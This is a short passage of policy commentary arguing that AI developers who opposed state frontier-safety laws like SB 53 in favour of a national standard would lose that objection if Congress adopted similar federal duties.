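Finally, several developers said in 2025 that they objected to state laws because frontier safety needed a national standard. That objection would no longer apply if Congress offered one with duties similar to SB 53's. A company that then opposed the federal duties would need a new reason, such as evidence that they don't work. Without one, it would be fair to conclude that the company had called for a national standard only to persuade California lawmakers.
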